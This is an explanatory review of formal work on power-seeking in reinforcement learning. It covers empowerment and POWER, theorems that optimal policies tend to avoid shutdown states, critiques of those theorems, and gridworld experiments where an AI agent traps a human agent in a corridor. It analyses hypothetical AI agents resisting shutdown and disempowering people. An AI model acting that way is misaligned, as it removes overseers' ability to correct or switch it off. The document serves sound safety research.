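Empowerment is an older, information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its environment. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) defines it as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state. Mutual information is the number of bits one learns about the actions by seeing the outcome. If every action leads to the same random mix of states, seeing the outcome gives no information about the action, so empowerment is zero however many states there are.

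When nothing is random, empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. From the start of the four-cell world, an agent can be in three cells after one step (1.6 bits) and in all four after two steps (2 bits). From the switch, it can only stay there (0 bits). This measure has the advantage of not requiring a distribution over reward functions, since the choice of distribution can greatly change a count. Researchers also use empowerment as a motive for learning agents, and Leibfried and colleagues note that it can lead an agent to balance a pole without explicit reward. When they combined it with ordinary rewards on simulated robots, early performance improved and final performance was competitive with other methods.

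Turner and colleagues object that measuring empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, n, and that this choice ignores how far-sighted the agent is. They also describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as n grows, whereas POWER does converge as γ approaches 1.

A deeper problem is that empowerment measures only where the agent can end up. Suppose one restaurant offers two starters and two desserts in any combination, while another offers the same dishes as two set menus. (Turner and colleagues give an example with the same structure.) At both restaurants the diner can reach two possible dishes at each course, so empowerment is the same. But only the first always lets the diner have both the best starter and the best dessert. If each dish has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, without discounting, the average optimal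 value is 1.33 at the first restaurant and 1.23 at the second.

Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by measuring the information between actions and whole trajectories, but they still think POWER fits MDPs better because it is built from optimal value. In his thesis, Turner conjectures a lower bound on POWER in terms of empowerment for deterministic worlds with an absorbing state, based on the idea that the agent can at least pick the best state it can reach after t steps. The bound is fairly weak. With γ at 0.9 and 3 bits of one-step empowerment, it would guarantee a POWER of only 0.54 under uniform rewards.

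### Measures of behaviour

None of these quantities requires observing an agent's behavior, but studying trained agents usually does. The simplest measurement is the shutdown rate, the share of reward functions whose agent enters a shutdown state from a given start within a given number of steps. For exactly solved agents with no ties and no time limit, the shutdown rate equals the optimality probability of the paths that end in shutdown. In the four-cell world, it is 25% when γ is near 1 and the rewards are uniform.

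A shutdown rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. An agent that moves at random in the four-cell world eventually steps on the switch in every run, so 25% is low by comparison. An agent that has learned nothing and stands still has a shutdown rate of zero, but it would be odd to call that power-seeking.

One can also record the share of agents that pass through high-POWER states, using a cut-off such as the top tenth of all states. This share is easy to misread. Harris's maps of POWER in mazes show that far-sighted agents have the most POWER near the centre, and many agents will cross the centre simply because it is on the shortest route to their destination. The measure is more informative where the agent has a choice of routes. In the detour example, only a third of optimal agents ever visit the northern state, even though it has more POWER than the alternative.

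A third possibility is to plot POWER at each state along an agent's path. Turner compares a policy to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it, and gives an example of a policy that takes the most POWER-seeking action in one state and the least POWER-seeking action in the next. He therefore doesn't sort whole policies into those that seek power and those that don't. Harris similarly expects a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to reach a position useful for almost any goal, then use it up making paperclips. He hypothesises that POWER first rises and then falls along most paths, and suggests testing this by running agents in gridworlds, but reports no results.

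The mathematics limits what such a plot can show. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, each reversible step raises POWER by at most 0.01, and at γ = 1 no action can raise it on average. The reader who brought up the paperclip maker similarly asked whether babies would have more power than adults, since every decision closes off some options, and Harris agreed with the reasoning.

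POWER can fall by much more. In the four-cell world with γ near 1, every cell except the switch has a POWER of about 0.8, because the agent can still reach all four cells and stay in any of them. Stepping onto the switch immediately cuts this to 0.5. An agent that walks to the far cell and stays there for good is just as committed to its goal, but it keeps its 0.8 because it could still walk back. Under uniform rewards, POWER cannot fall below 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only if the agent has locked itself in, so a pure maximiser would not end with zero POWER, as Harris wrote it should.

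## What the theorems predict for optimal policies

Every count so far has needed a rule for drawing rewards, and a different rule could change the result. To avoid choosing a rule, Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

### Three endings and six orderings

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end with either a cherry or an apple. The agent assigns a utility to each of these three outcomes and picks the one with the highest utility.

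Suppose the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to hand them out:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two rows of the table and survival in four. We can count the rows here because there are only three endings, but the table for a large environment would be too long to write out, so the proof swaps utilities instead. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the first row into the third, and swapping those of death and the apple turns it into the last. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fourth and fifth. Each ordering that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

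This argument works only if all the partners are different, and they are. A swap with the cherry always leaves the cherry on top and a swap with the apple leaves the apple on top, so the two swaps never produce the same row. Repeating a swap recovers the original row, so the same swap can't give two death-favouring rows the same partner.

The result does not depend on the specific utilities 10, 5 and 0. With utilities of 10, 0 and 0, there are only three distinct versions, of which one favours death and two favour survival. With 10, 10 and 0, there are also three. Death ties with a fruit in two of them and comes last in the third, so no version strictly favours death.

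### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make by rearranging its rewards among the states. The table above shows one complete orbit. If there are eight states with eight different rewards, the orbit contains 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 reward functions. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a claim that holds inside every orbit covers all reward functions.

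Turner and colleagues compare an orbit to an electorate in which each version has one vote. An action a does at least as well as another action a′ "for most reward functions", written a ≥most a′, if in every orbit

(number of versions for which a is optimal and a′ is not) ≥ (number of versions for which a′ is optimal and a is not)

Versions of the reward function for which both a and a′ are optimal, or neither is, are not counted. The relation a ≥most a′ is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it also holds when the counts for a and a′ are equal. The theorems therefore usually have a second part, which gives a condition under which the reverse relation, a′ ≥most a, is false. When that condition is met, at least one orbit has a strict majority for a.

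The relation also compares only two things at a time. In the table, half of the orderings put the cherry above death and half put the apple above death, but only a third put both above death. Even if several "most" statements are each true, it does not follow that most reward functions satisfy all of them at once.

The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions, which one can shuffle in the same way. If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and a has at least as high an optimality probability as a′. Another distribution might nearly always give the highest reward to shutdown, and most of its draws would then favour shutdown. The theorems allow this, since they only imply that, among the shuffled copies of the distribution, those that favour shutdown don't outnumber those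 that favour avoiding it.

### Keeping options open

The first main result concerns an agent choosing between two actions. Each policy the agent might follow afterwards produces a future, which Turner and colleagues record as the total discounted time the agent spends in each state. The futures of action a contain a copy of the futures of a′ if, after we swap some pairs of states, every future of a′ becomes a future of a. Suppose this is so, and suppose the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them now (or an action with identical effects). Then, for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

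P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

where P is the optimality probability. If a also leads to some extra future, and that future is the single best one for some reward function, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. A parallel result holds for POWER, the measure of a state's average optimal value, under slightly different conditions.

The running example has eight states: a start, a shutdown state and two rooms, each with an entrance and two inner spots. The agent can't leave a room once inside. In the right-hand room it can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room it can stay only at the lower spot, because from the upper spot it has to step back down. If we swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, every future on the left becomes a future on the right. So if a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping its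 rewards in the same way gives a reward function that makes going right strictly better.

That guarantees that at least as many versions of a reward function favour right as favour left, though the numbers can be equal. For example, a reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else has eight versions. Three favour left, three favour right, one favours shutdown, and one puts the reward on the start, which leaves the agent indifferent.

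In other orbits, the extra option on the right can make going right optimal for both twins. If the upper right spot gives a reward of 1 and the lower left spot gives 0.9, a far-sighted agent goes right and collects 1 forever. In the twin, the upper left spot gives 1 and the lower right spot gives 0.9. The agent could collect the 1 only on every other step, for an average of 0.5, so it again goes right and collects 0.9 on every step.

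The result holds at every discount rate, but its conditions are hard to meet because the futures have to match step by step. Adding one more cell to the corridor into the right-hand room would break the match, even though the room would still have the better choice of places to stay.

### Where far-sighted agents end up

A longer corridor makes no difference to a sufficiently patient agent. When γ equals 1, Turner and colleagues have the agent maximise its average reward per step over unlimited time, so events that happen only finitely many times have no effect. The average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The simplest long-run pattern is staying in one state forever, and another is alternating between two states.

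Let D and D′ be two sets of these lasting patterns. If D contains a copy of D′, and the other patterns that could be uniquely best involve none of the same states, then

P(ending up in D is optimal) ≥most P(ending up in D′ is optimal)

If there are at least two states where the agent could stay for good, then for any such state x, ending up somewhere other than x is optimal for most reward functions, in the voting sense above. If there are at least three, it is not also true that ending up in x is optimal for most reward functions. The proof again uses a swap, this time between the rewards of x and another state.

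Now let x be shutdown. An agent can't leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere never entered it. The result that agents tend to end up elsewhere therefore implies that they tend to avoid shutdown. It gives no reason to expect them to avoid an ordinary state, such as the middle of a room, because a robot may cross the middle many times without settling there.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. When a ghost is immediately to the left, going left leads to a single game-over screen. The other directions lead to thousands of lasting patterns, none of which Pac-Man can reach by going left. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score. Those patterns include other game-over screens, with Pac-Man caught elsewhere and different pellets eaten, so the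 result covers only immediate death. An agent that avoids the ghost may still be heading for a later game-over screen that gives it more reward.

### The n-to-1 result

So far, the theorems guarantee only that survival is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative. Turner and colleagues suspected that the margin grows with the number of options, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that a set with 500 times as many options as another contains the optimal choice for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

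In their definition, a set of options B contains n copies of a set A if there are n swaps that each carry A into B, and if each swap leaves the other copies where they are. (The useful case is the one where the copies are separate.) The full set of available options must also stay the same under these swaps. Then, in every orbit,

(number of versions favouring B) ≥ n × (number of versions favouring A)

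B is therefore at least as good as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. The two fruit outcomes contain two copies of the death outcome, which gives the 4 to 2 split in the table. In the world with two rooms, the agent can stay for good in three states besides shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit when the agent maximises average reward. Drawing the reward of each of the four lasting states independently also gave 75%, but the new result holds for the orbit of any reward function.

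Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best choice. They did not calculate this figure.

Agents that don't maximise utility also tend to survive. An agent that always picks the ending with the lowest utility dies in only two of the six orderings, the two in which death ranks last. An agent that picks at random among all endings worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two orderings and has an even chance of dying in the other four. For all these agents, reassigning the utilities among the endings can change the choice from death to a fruit, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. An agent that goes left whatever its utilities are lacks this property, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

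### What the proofs leave out

The theorems on optimal policies assume a finite environment whose full state the agent can see. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but they haven't proved it.

Chance can also break the symmetry. A swap of states turns one certain outcome into another certain outcome, and it can never turn a certain outcome into a gamble. Suppose that going right in the small game gives Pac-Man a cherry or an apple with equal probability, whatever he does. Survival is then worth the average of the two fruits, and the vote depends on the utilities we started with:

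| Utilities | Orderings favouring death | Orderings favouring survival | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A critic who discussed the theorems with Turner online made a similar point about the full game. If one ghost moves at random, immediate death still leads to one certain screen, but a surviving player can't guarantee reaching any particular later screen. Swapping screens then can't turn the certain outcome of dying into one of the survivor's uncertain outcomes. The proof therefore no longer rules out that most reward functions favour dying, though this doesn't show that they do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy and hope for a future version that needs only approximate copies.

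Another gap is that the results about lasting patterns hold for average reward, not discounted reward. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, though how close depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work. The gap matters because the best choice can change with γ, as it did in the four-cell world.

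"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend not to break the vase immediately, because the robot can still break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. But if each combination of robot position and vase condition has its own independent reward, half of the lasting states have a broken vase, so half of far-sighted robots will end up in a room with a broken vase. A robot can leave the vase intact at first to keep its options open and still break it later.

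### The objection about reversible actions

The same critic also complained, more generally, that in many environments most optimal policies give up POWER at the first opportunity. For example, suppose a one-way street has five parking places, the last of which is the off switch. At each place, a car can stay or drive on to the next. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, the five places have POWER of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. A car that always kept as much POWER as possible would stay at the first place forever, since it could still drive on later. But the first place has the highest reward for only one reward function in five. For the other four fifths, the car should leave at once, even though it can never return to the first place.

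The problem arises wherever the agent can undo an action, and staying put is the extreme case. A patient agent loses no POWER by taking an action it can undo, so that action always ranks at least as high by POWER as one it can't undo. Most reward functions may still favour the irreversible action, because it leads to most of the states worth reaching.

Turner answered that the theorem correctly describes where the cars end up. Four of the five places are not the off switch, and for 80% of reward functions the optimal policy is to park before reaching it. He also gave a condition under which an action tends both to be optimal and to gain POWER. The action and its alternative must lead to sets of lasting patterns that don't overlap, and the action's set must contain a copy of the alternative's. The choice between staying and driving on fails this condition, because a car that waits can still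 reach everything ahead of it. Pac-Man's choice between the ghost and the rest of the maze meets it, because once he turns away he can no longer reach the screen that shows this particular death. Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this better.

Turner and colleagues call such a choice a fork in the road, and they think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. With this answer the theorem still holds, but the claim in their title becomes narrower. Optimal policies tend to seek power at these forks, but elsewhere most of them may move steadily towards less POWER, as the cars do.

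### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney asks how much of the thesis holds without discounted rewards. He models decisions as trees that end in one of finitely many outcomes, and gives the agent random utilities for those outcomes. The utilities can follow any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, does not rule out any pattern of utilities, and gives total indifference probability zero. An option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

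Part of the thesis holds up well. If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with a randomly sampled reward function is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller one, the agent will almost certainly choose the larger set, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a dead agent gets a single lottery, and a living agent could usually get about the same one by doing nothing.

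Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do in all such cases. His proof uses a choice like the one between a veto and a boost over four outcomes. With the veto, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. With the boost, it gives one outcome of its choice probability 1/2 and each of the others probability 1/6.

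| Agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad does best with the veto, which protects against that outcome, while an agent that finds only one outcome good does best with the boost, which makes that outcome more likely. Permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change this, because every utility function in the first row's orbit favours the veto and every one in the second row's orbit favours the boost. Predicting the agent's choice therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

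Tarsney concludes that the thesis is partly true but may have limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find such power attractive unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to try. The thesis may predict little in a world where many agents keep each other in check. This limitation seems to matter more for money and influence, which usually come with trade-offs, than for avoiding shutdown, since shutdown leaves an agent so few options. Even so, resisting shutdown might provoke a response that closes some of the agent's options.

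### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems apply and a system would resist shutdown, this doesn't establish that it would disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the premise that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower people. Resistance to shutdown comes in at a later step. It explains why we couldn't turn off a system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why a system would try to take over.

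Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible. Against this, he cites Gallow's reply that disempowering humans could close off options, since it may leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. The second is that the theorems already show agents gaining power by keeping their options open. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use it to help people or to do something harmless, such as drinking green tea.

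Tarsney gives an example of people having power without taking any from others. A group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the question of when seeking power means disempowering others to future work.

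Thorstad is right that the theorems don't supply the missing premise, and Turner and colleagues don't claim they do. They write that they don't yet understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Resistance to shutdown would matter even without a takeover, because switching off a system that has the wrong goal is the simplest way to stop it.

Thorstad also describes an apparently easy fix for shutdown avoidance, which is to replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of each room's futures, the theorem about keeping options open implies that going there does at least as well as entering either room for most reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently, and there are 97 states in Dreamland and three lasting states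 elsewhere, 97% of far-sighted agents would go to Dreamland. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to accept that the fix works. One could object that a sophisticated agent would treat all sheep-counting alike, but that objection abandons the counting of states on which the original argument depends.

A reward function written by a person would probably give the same reward for any number of sheep, which would make Dreamland a single option again. But if the reward depends on a few features, thousands of different Pac-Man screens may also reduce to a handful of options, which would lower the n in the n-to-1 result.

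### Equal votes and designers' choices

The definition of "most" counts every version in an orbit equally, but people don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others and usually try to specify a good one.

Thorstad develops the objection with an agent in the world with two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, each inner spot on the left at 2, each inner spot on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. This reward function has 1,680 distinct versions, and if the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, or 19%. But the agent maximises its own values, and Thorstad asks why the other versions should be relevant to its behaviour. The natural answer is that the agent was lucky, and a slightly different design or training environment would have given it one of the others.

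He doubts that this is true of capable systems with reasonable training. As a comparison, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those values the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values give a crime the highest value, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

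This is a correct objection to reading the counts as forecasts. A swap proves that a reward function favouring survival exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it. The counts can therefore overstate or understate how often survival is optimal. For example, a designer who rewards fruit and gives no thought to death will probably leave death's reward at 0, which makes survival optimal every time instead of two times in three.

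Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to specify the versions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In the game with three endings, ranking death highest is easy, but the resulting Pac-Man runs straight into the ghost and never collects fruit. A designer who wants an agent that does its job and accepts shutdown needs a richer environment, for example one whose state includes whether someone has asked the agent to stop. The reward function must then make shutdown best after a request and the job best otherwise. Perhaps only a small share of shuffled versions do this, but that share doesn't measure how hard such a function is for a person to write.

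## Gridworld experiments with exactly solved agents

The theorems compare options but do not measure how much POWER an agent has in each part of a particular world. In October 2022, Harris published maps showing POWER in every cell of several gridworlds, first with one agent and then with two. He did the work at Gladstone AI, which he co-founded, and Simon Suo helped with the code and concepts. Harris drew independent rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and computed each optimal policy by value iteration. The agents did not learn from experience, although he often writes of "training" them.

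A reward function drawn this way almost always has exactly one optimal policy, so Harris treats the reward function as a complete explanation of what the agent does. This is reasonable for exactly solved agents but not necessarily for trained ones.

### One agent in a maze

The smallest world is an open 3x3 grid, where the agent can move in the four compass directions or stay put. The agent can reach any cell within two steps from the centre, but needs four steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner. Harris found the most POWER in the centre and less where the agent has fewer cells nearby.

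This is easy to check by hand for a very short-sighted agent (γ close to 0), because its POWER is the average of the best reward it can reach in one move. It can choose among three cells from a corner (POWER 0.75), four from the middle of an edge (0.80) and five from the centre (0.83).

The second world is a 7x7 maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. The same arithmetic gives 0.80 for a three-way junction, 0.75 for a corridor and 0.67 for a dead end. All junctions have about the same POWER wherever they lie in the maze, because the agent hardly considers anything beyond its next move.

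Harris then raised the discount rate in steps from 0.01 to 0.99, and the high POWER values became concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. He compares two junctions that offer the same number of immediate moves. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, while from the other it can reach any cell in 7 steps or fewer. The two junctions have about equal POWER for a short-sighted agent, but the second has more for a far-sighted one. Harris reports the same change in an irregular 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's face, in other environments, and at every scale.

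The maps make this concentration look more dramatic than it is. In the animation of the maze, Harris resets the colours in every frame, so the best cell is always bright yellow and the worst always dark blue, however small the gap between them. He notes that POWER itself rises everywhere as the agent becomes more far-sighted. (This is true in grids where the agent can stay in any cell, though not in every environment.)

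The gaps in POWER between cells must become small as γ approaches 1, because Turner and colleagues proved that one reversible step changes POWER by at most 1 − γ. Every cell in the maze is within 7 steps of the central junction, so at γ = 0.99 a cell's POWER can be at most 0.07 lower than that junction's. At γ = 0.01, a dead end has 0.13 less POWER than a junction. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 31/32, or about 0.97, because the agent can reach the best of the 31 cells from anywhere and stay there, and the few extra steps it needs from a dead end make almost no difference.

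The maps also don't measure how often agents visit each cell. A sufficiently patient agent walks to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. Each of the 31 cells is equally likely to be that cell, so about 3% of such agents would settle at any given cell, whether it is the central junction or a dead end. The grids have no shutdown state, so the experiments don't test whether agents avoid one. When a reader asked about the limited length of human lives, Harris suggested adding a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns.

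From the maps, he also suspected that several far-sighted agents might compete for the most useful positions if those positions are few. An experiment with one agent can't show whether they would, so he added a second agent.

### Two agents solved in turn

POWER is hard to define for two agents, because the best policy for each depends on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own, may not settle the definition, because a world can have several equilibria and each agent could then have several values of POWER in the same position.

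Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoided this problem by solving the agents one after the other. They call the first agent H, for human, and the second A, for a powerful AI. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for H and another for A. Each assigns a number to every joint position, meaning every combination of a cell for H and a cell for A.
2. Compute H's optimal policy on the assumption that A moves at random.
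3. Freeze H's policy, and compute A's optimal policy against it.
4. Calculate how much future reward each agent gets from every joint position under these two policies, normalise it as in the one-agent formula, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a person that the person would appear to stand still. A therefore knows all of H's policy, whereas H planned for an AI that nobody had yet optimised. H's policy is no longer the best one once A acts on purpose, but H can't revise it.

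Each joint position now has two values, one for each agent, and the correlation between them measures how much the agents benefit from the same positions. Suppose a person and an AI both want a house with a swimming pool. A big hole in the back yard is useful to both, which raises the correlation. When the correlation is negative, positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

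The first experiments used a 3x3 grid, which has 81 joint positions. When both agents had the same reward function, their POWER was identical at every joint position, so the correlation was 1. H had slightly more POWER when A was in the centre and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914). A was pursuing H's goals and was better at it, so A's freedom of movement was worth more to H than H's own.

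When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5. Neither agent was rewarded for opposing the other, yet each tended to do well where the other did badly. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default.

The maze has 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions, and again the agents had independent rewards. At γ = 0.1, Harris and simonsdsuo found a correlation of −0.54. H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and A was in a dead end. In one comparison with H in the same cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction. A's POWER depended on its own position and hardly at all on H's.

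With γ at 0.99, central positions became the valuable ones, as they had for a single agent. The correlation was still negative but weakened to −0.32. Looking further ahead therefore made the conflict milder in this version of the maze, although the one-agent maps had suggested that far-sighted agents might have more to compete for.

On the 3x3 grid, the POWER correlation reached zero when A had about a 0.2 probability of receiving an exact copy of H's reward function instead of an unrelated one. At that probability, one AI in five shares H's goals completely, while the other four have unrelated goals and conflict with H as much as before. The average is neutral because the fifth is helpful enough to offset the other four, so the result does not show that an AI whose goals overlap slightly with ours is harmless. Blending the rewards in some other way could also give a quite different threshold.

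### Where the conflict comes from

In these first experiments, the agents could occupy the same cell and pass through each other, so it is odd that A's position affected H at all.

The explanation is that each agent gets a separate random reward for every joint position, so when A takes a step, H faces a completely different set of rewards over the cells it can move to. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge this in a footnote and describe it as an indirect interaction.

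The agents interact only because a reward is drawn for each joint position, which accounts entirely for the correlations of −0.54 and −0.32. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's, so the correlation over all 961 combinations would be exactly zero.

To see how this lowers H's POWER, suppose H can choose between two cells and considers only the next step. If A can't move, each of H's cells has one possible reward, and the better of two uniform draws averages 0.67. If A may next be in either of two places, each of H's cells has two possible rewards. H expects A to move at random, so it picks the cell with the higher average reward and gets 0.62 on average. The more places A might go, the closer the cells' averages are to 0.5, and the less H gains by choosing. A lowers H's POWER here only by making H's reward harder to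 predict, without taking anything from H.

The same one-step calculation comes close to the figures for the maze. If H can choose from four cells, the calculation gives a POWER of 0.67 when A has three possible moves, as in a corridor, and 0.65 when A has four, as at a junction. The published values at γ = 0.1 were 0.680 and 0.653. The calculation also explains why H's position barely affects A. A knows H's next move, so it knows exactly what reward each of its own moves will bring.

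Some dependence of this kind is realistic. Drivers care where other cars are, and a shopkeeper cares what the shop next door sells. But when every joint position has an independent reward, a step by A matters as much to H as a step of its own, which is true of few human goals. The experiment supports the conclusion that an agent that can't update its plan does worse when something it cares about depends on another agent it can't predict. That could well apply to people living alongside a fast-learning AI, but it is weaker than the claim that agents with unrelated goals will compete for power.

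The correlation is also an average over all positions, so it can hide conflict as well as exaggerate it. For example, two friends playing Minecraft may have a positive correlation because they mostly benefit from each other's buildings, but they can still both want the same block of gold, which only one of them can mine.

### When the agents can block each other

For the last set of experiments, Harris and simonsdsuo added a rule that the two agents may not occupy the same cell. An agent in a corridor now blocks it, and the other has to find a way round. The rule removes the 31 positions in which the agents would overlap, leaving 930. It changed the correlation in opposite directions at the two discount rates:

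| Discount rate | Overlap allowed (961 positions) | Overlap forbidden (930 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule lowers both H's and A's POWER when they are next to each other. In the earlier comparison, A stood in the corridor cell next to H, so under the rule it blocks one of H's moves. This lowers H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640, below the 0.651 it has when A is at the junction. Because adjacent positions reduce POWER for both agents, they raise the correlation towards zero.

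The maps show that both agents are worse off in adjacent cells. Harris and Suo describe this as the agents collaborating to avoid each other, but nobody reported running the agents to see whether they moved apart.

For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse by letting A trap H in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. If A stands at the entrance while H is inside, H can't get out. The maps show that H's POWER is already much lower in the two cells where A could trap it when A is still two steps from closing the exit. A's POWER is at its highest in the whole maze in those same situations.

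Harris pointed out in reply to a reader that A gains more from being able to block the corridor than from blocking it. To keep H in, A has to stay at the entrance, which limits its own options. From two steps away, it can still choose whether to block the corridor. Harris and Suo were surprised that the effect appeared rather suddenly as they raised the discount rate, somewhere above 0.9. They didn't publish the data for the values in between.

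This is the closest the experiments come to one agent disempowering another. H's loss doesn't depend on the unusual reward draws, because an agent stuck in a corridor can't reach the rest of the maze, whatever its goal. But A gains because its reward depends on H's cell as well as its own, so trapping H gives A some control over which rewards are available. If A's reward depended only on its own cell, A would have little reason to trap H, except perhaps to keep H out of its path.

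Rerunning the maze with rewards that depend only on an agent's own cell would separate the two effects. The baseline for comparison would be a correlation of about −0.03 rather than zero. Leaving out the 31 shared positions would by itself produce that correlation if both agents valued the cells in the same way and never blocked each other.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on this maze. The rule changed the correlation by 0.09 in one case and 0.13 in the other, and the far-sighted result depends heavily on a single corridor. A correlation also doesn't measure how much POWER is at stake, so the two values of −0.45 may not represent equally serious conflicts.

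Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge that their conclusions are grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation", and that they published only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They believe that instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but would welcome evidence that it isn't. They also note that real rewards are sparser than uniform draws and often follow power laws, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than all the others.

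They also chose to have A always move at random while they computed H's policy. In early tests with a fixed, predictable A, H usually became more vulnerable once A optimised against it. They say the choice affected the results fairly strongly, but again didn't publish the figures. That fits with H's losses coming from planning for the wrong opponent, and it means the size of the conflict depends partly on a modelling decision with no obviously correct answer.

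The procedure is also of little use for studying opponents of similar ability, such as two good chess players, because A always knows H's entire policy in advance. Most practical questions about people and AI systems concern the period before either side has such an advantage in learning.

### POWERplay and later gridworlds

Harris released the code for his LessWrong series on 24 October 2022, according to the forum's topic page *Power Seeking (AI)*. The toolchain, POWERplay, is written in Python and estimates POWER for one agent or for two agents solved in turn. Users can define their own environments and policies, and can reproduce any figure from the series through a single command interface. The download is about 500 megabytes because it includes finished example runs. Gladstone AI hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could repeat the experiments within an hour and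 have new results within a week.

Despite this, there seem to be no published studies that use POWERplay or independently repeat the two-agent results. The most closely related later work uses other measures of power.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) supports the one-agent maps. It uses a form of empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control. This measure is high where the agent's choice of skill greatly affects how quickly it can reach later states. In an open 5x5 grid, the centre has the highest value. In an 8x8 grid divided by walls, the gaps in the walls have high values, much like the junctions in Harris's maze. The two different measures give similar cells high values, which suggests that the pattern comes more from the layout of the grids than from the definition of POWER.

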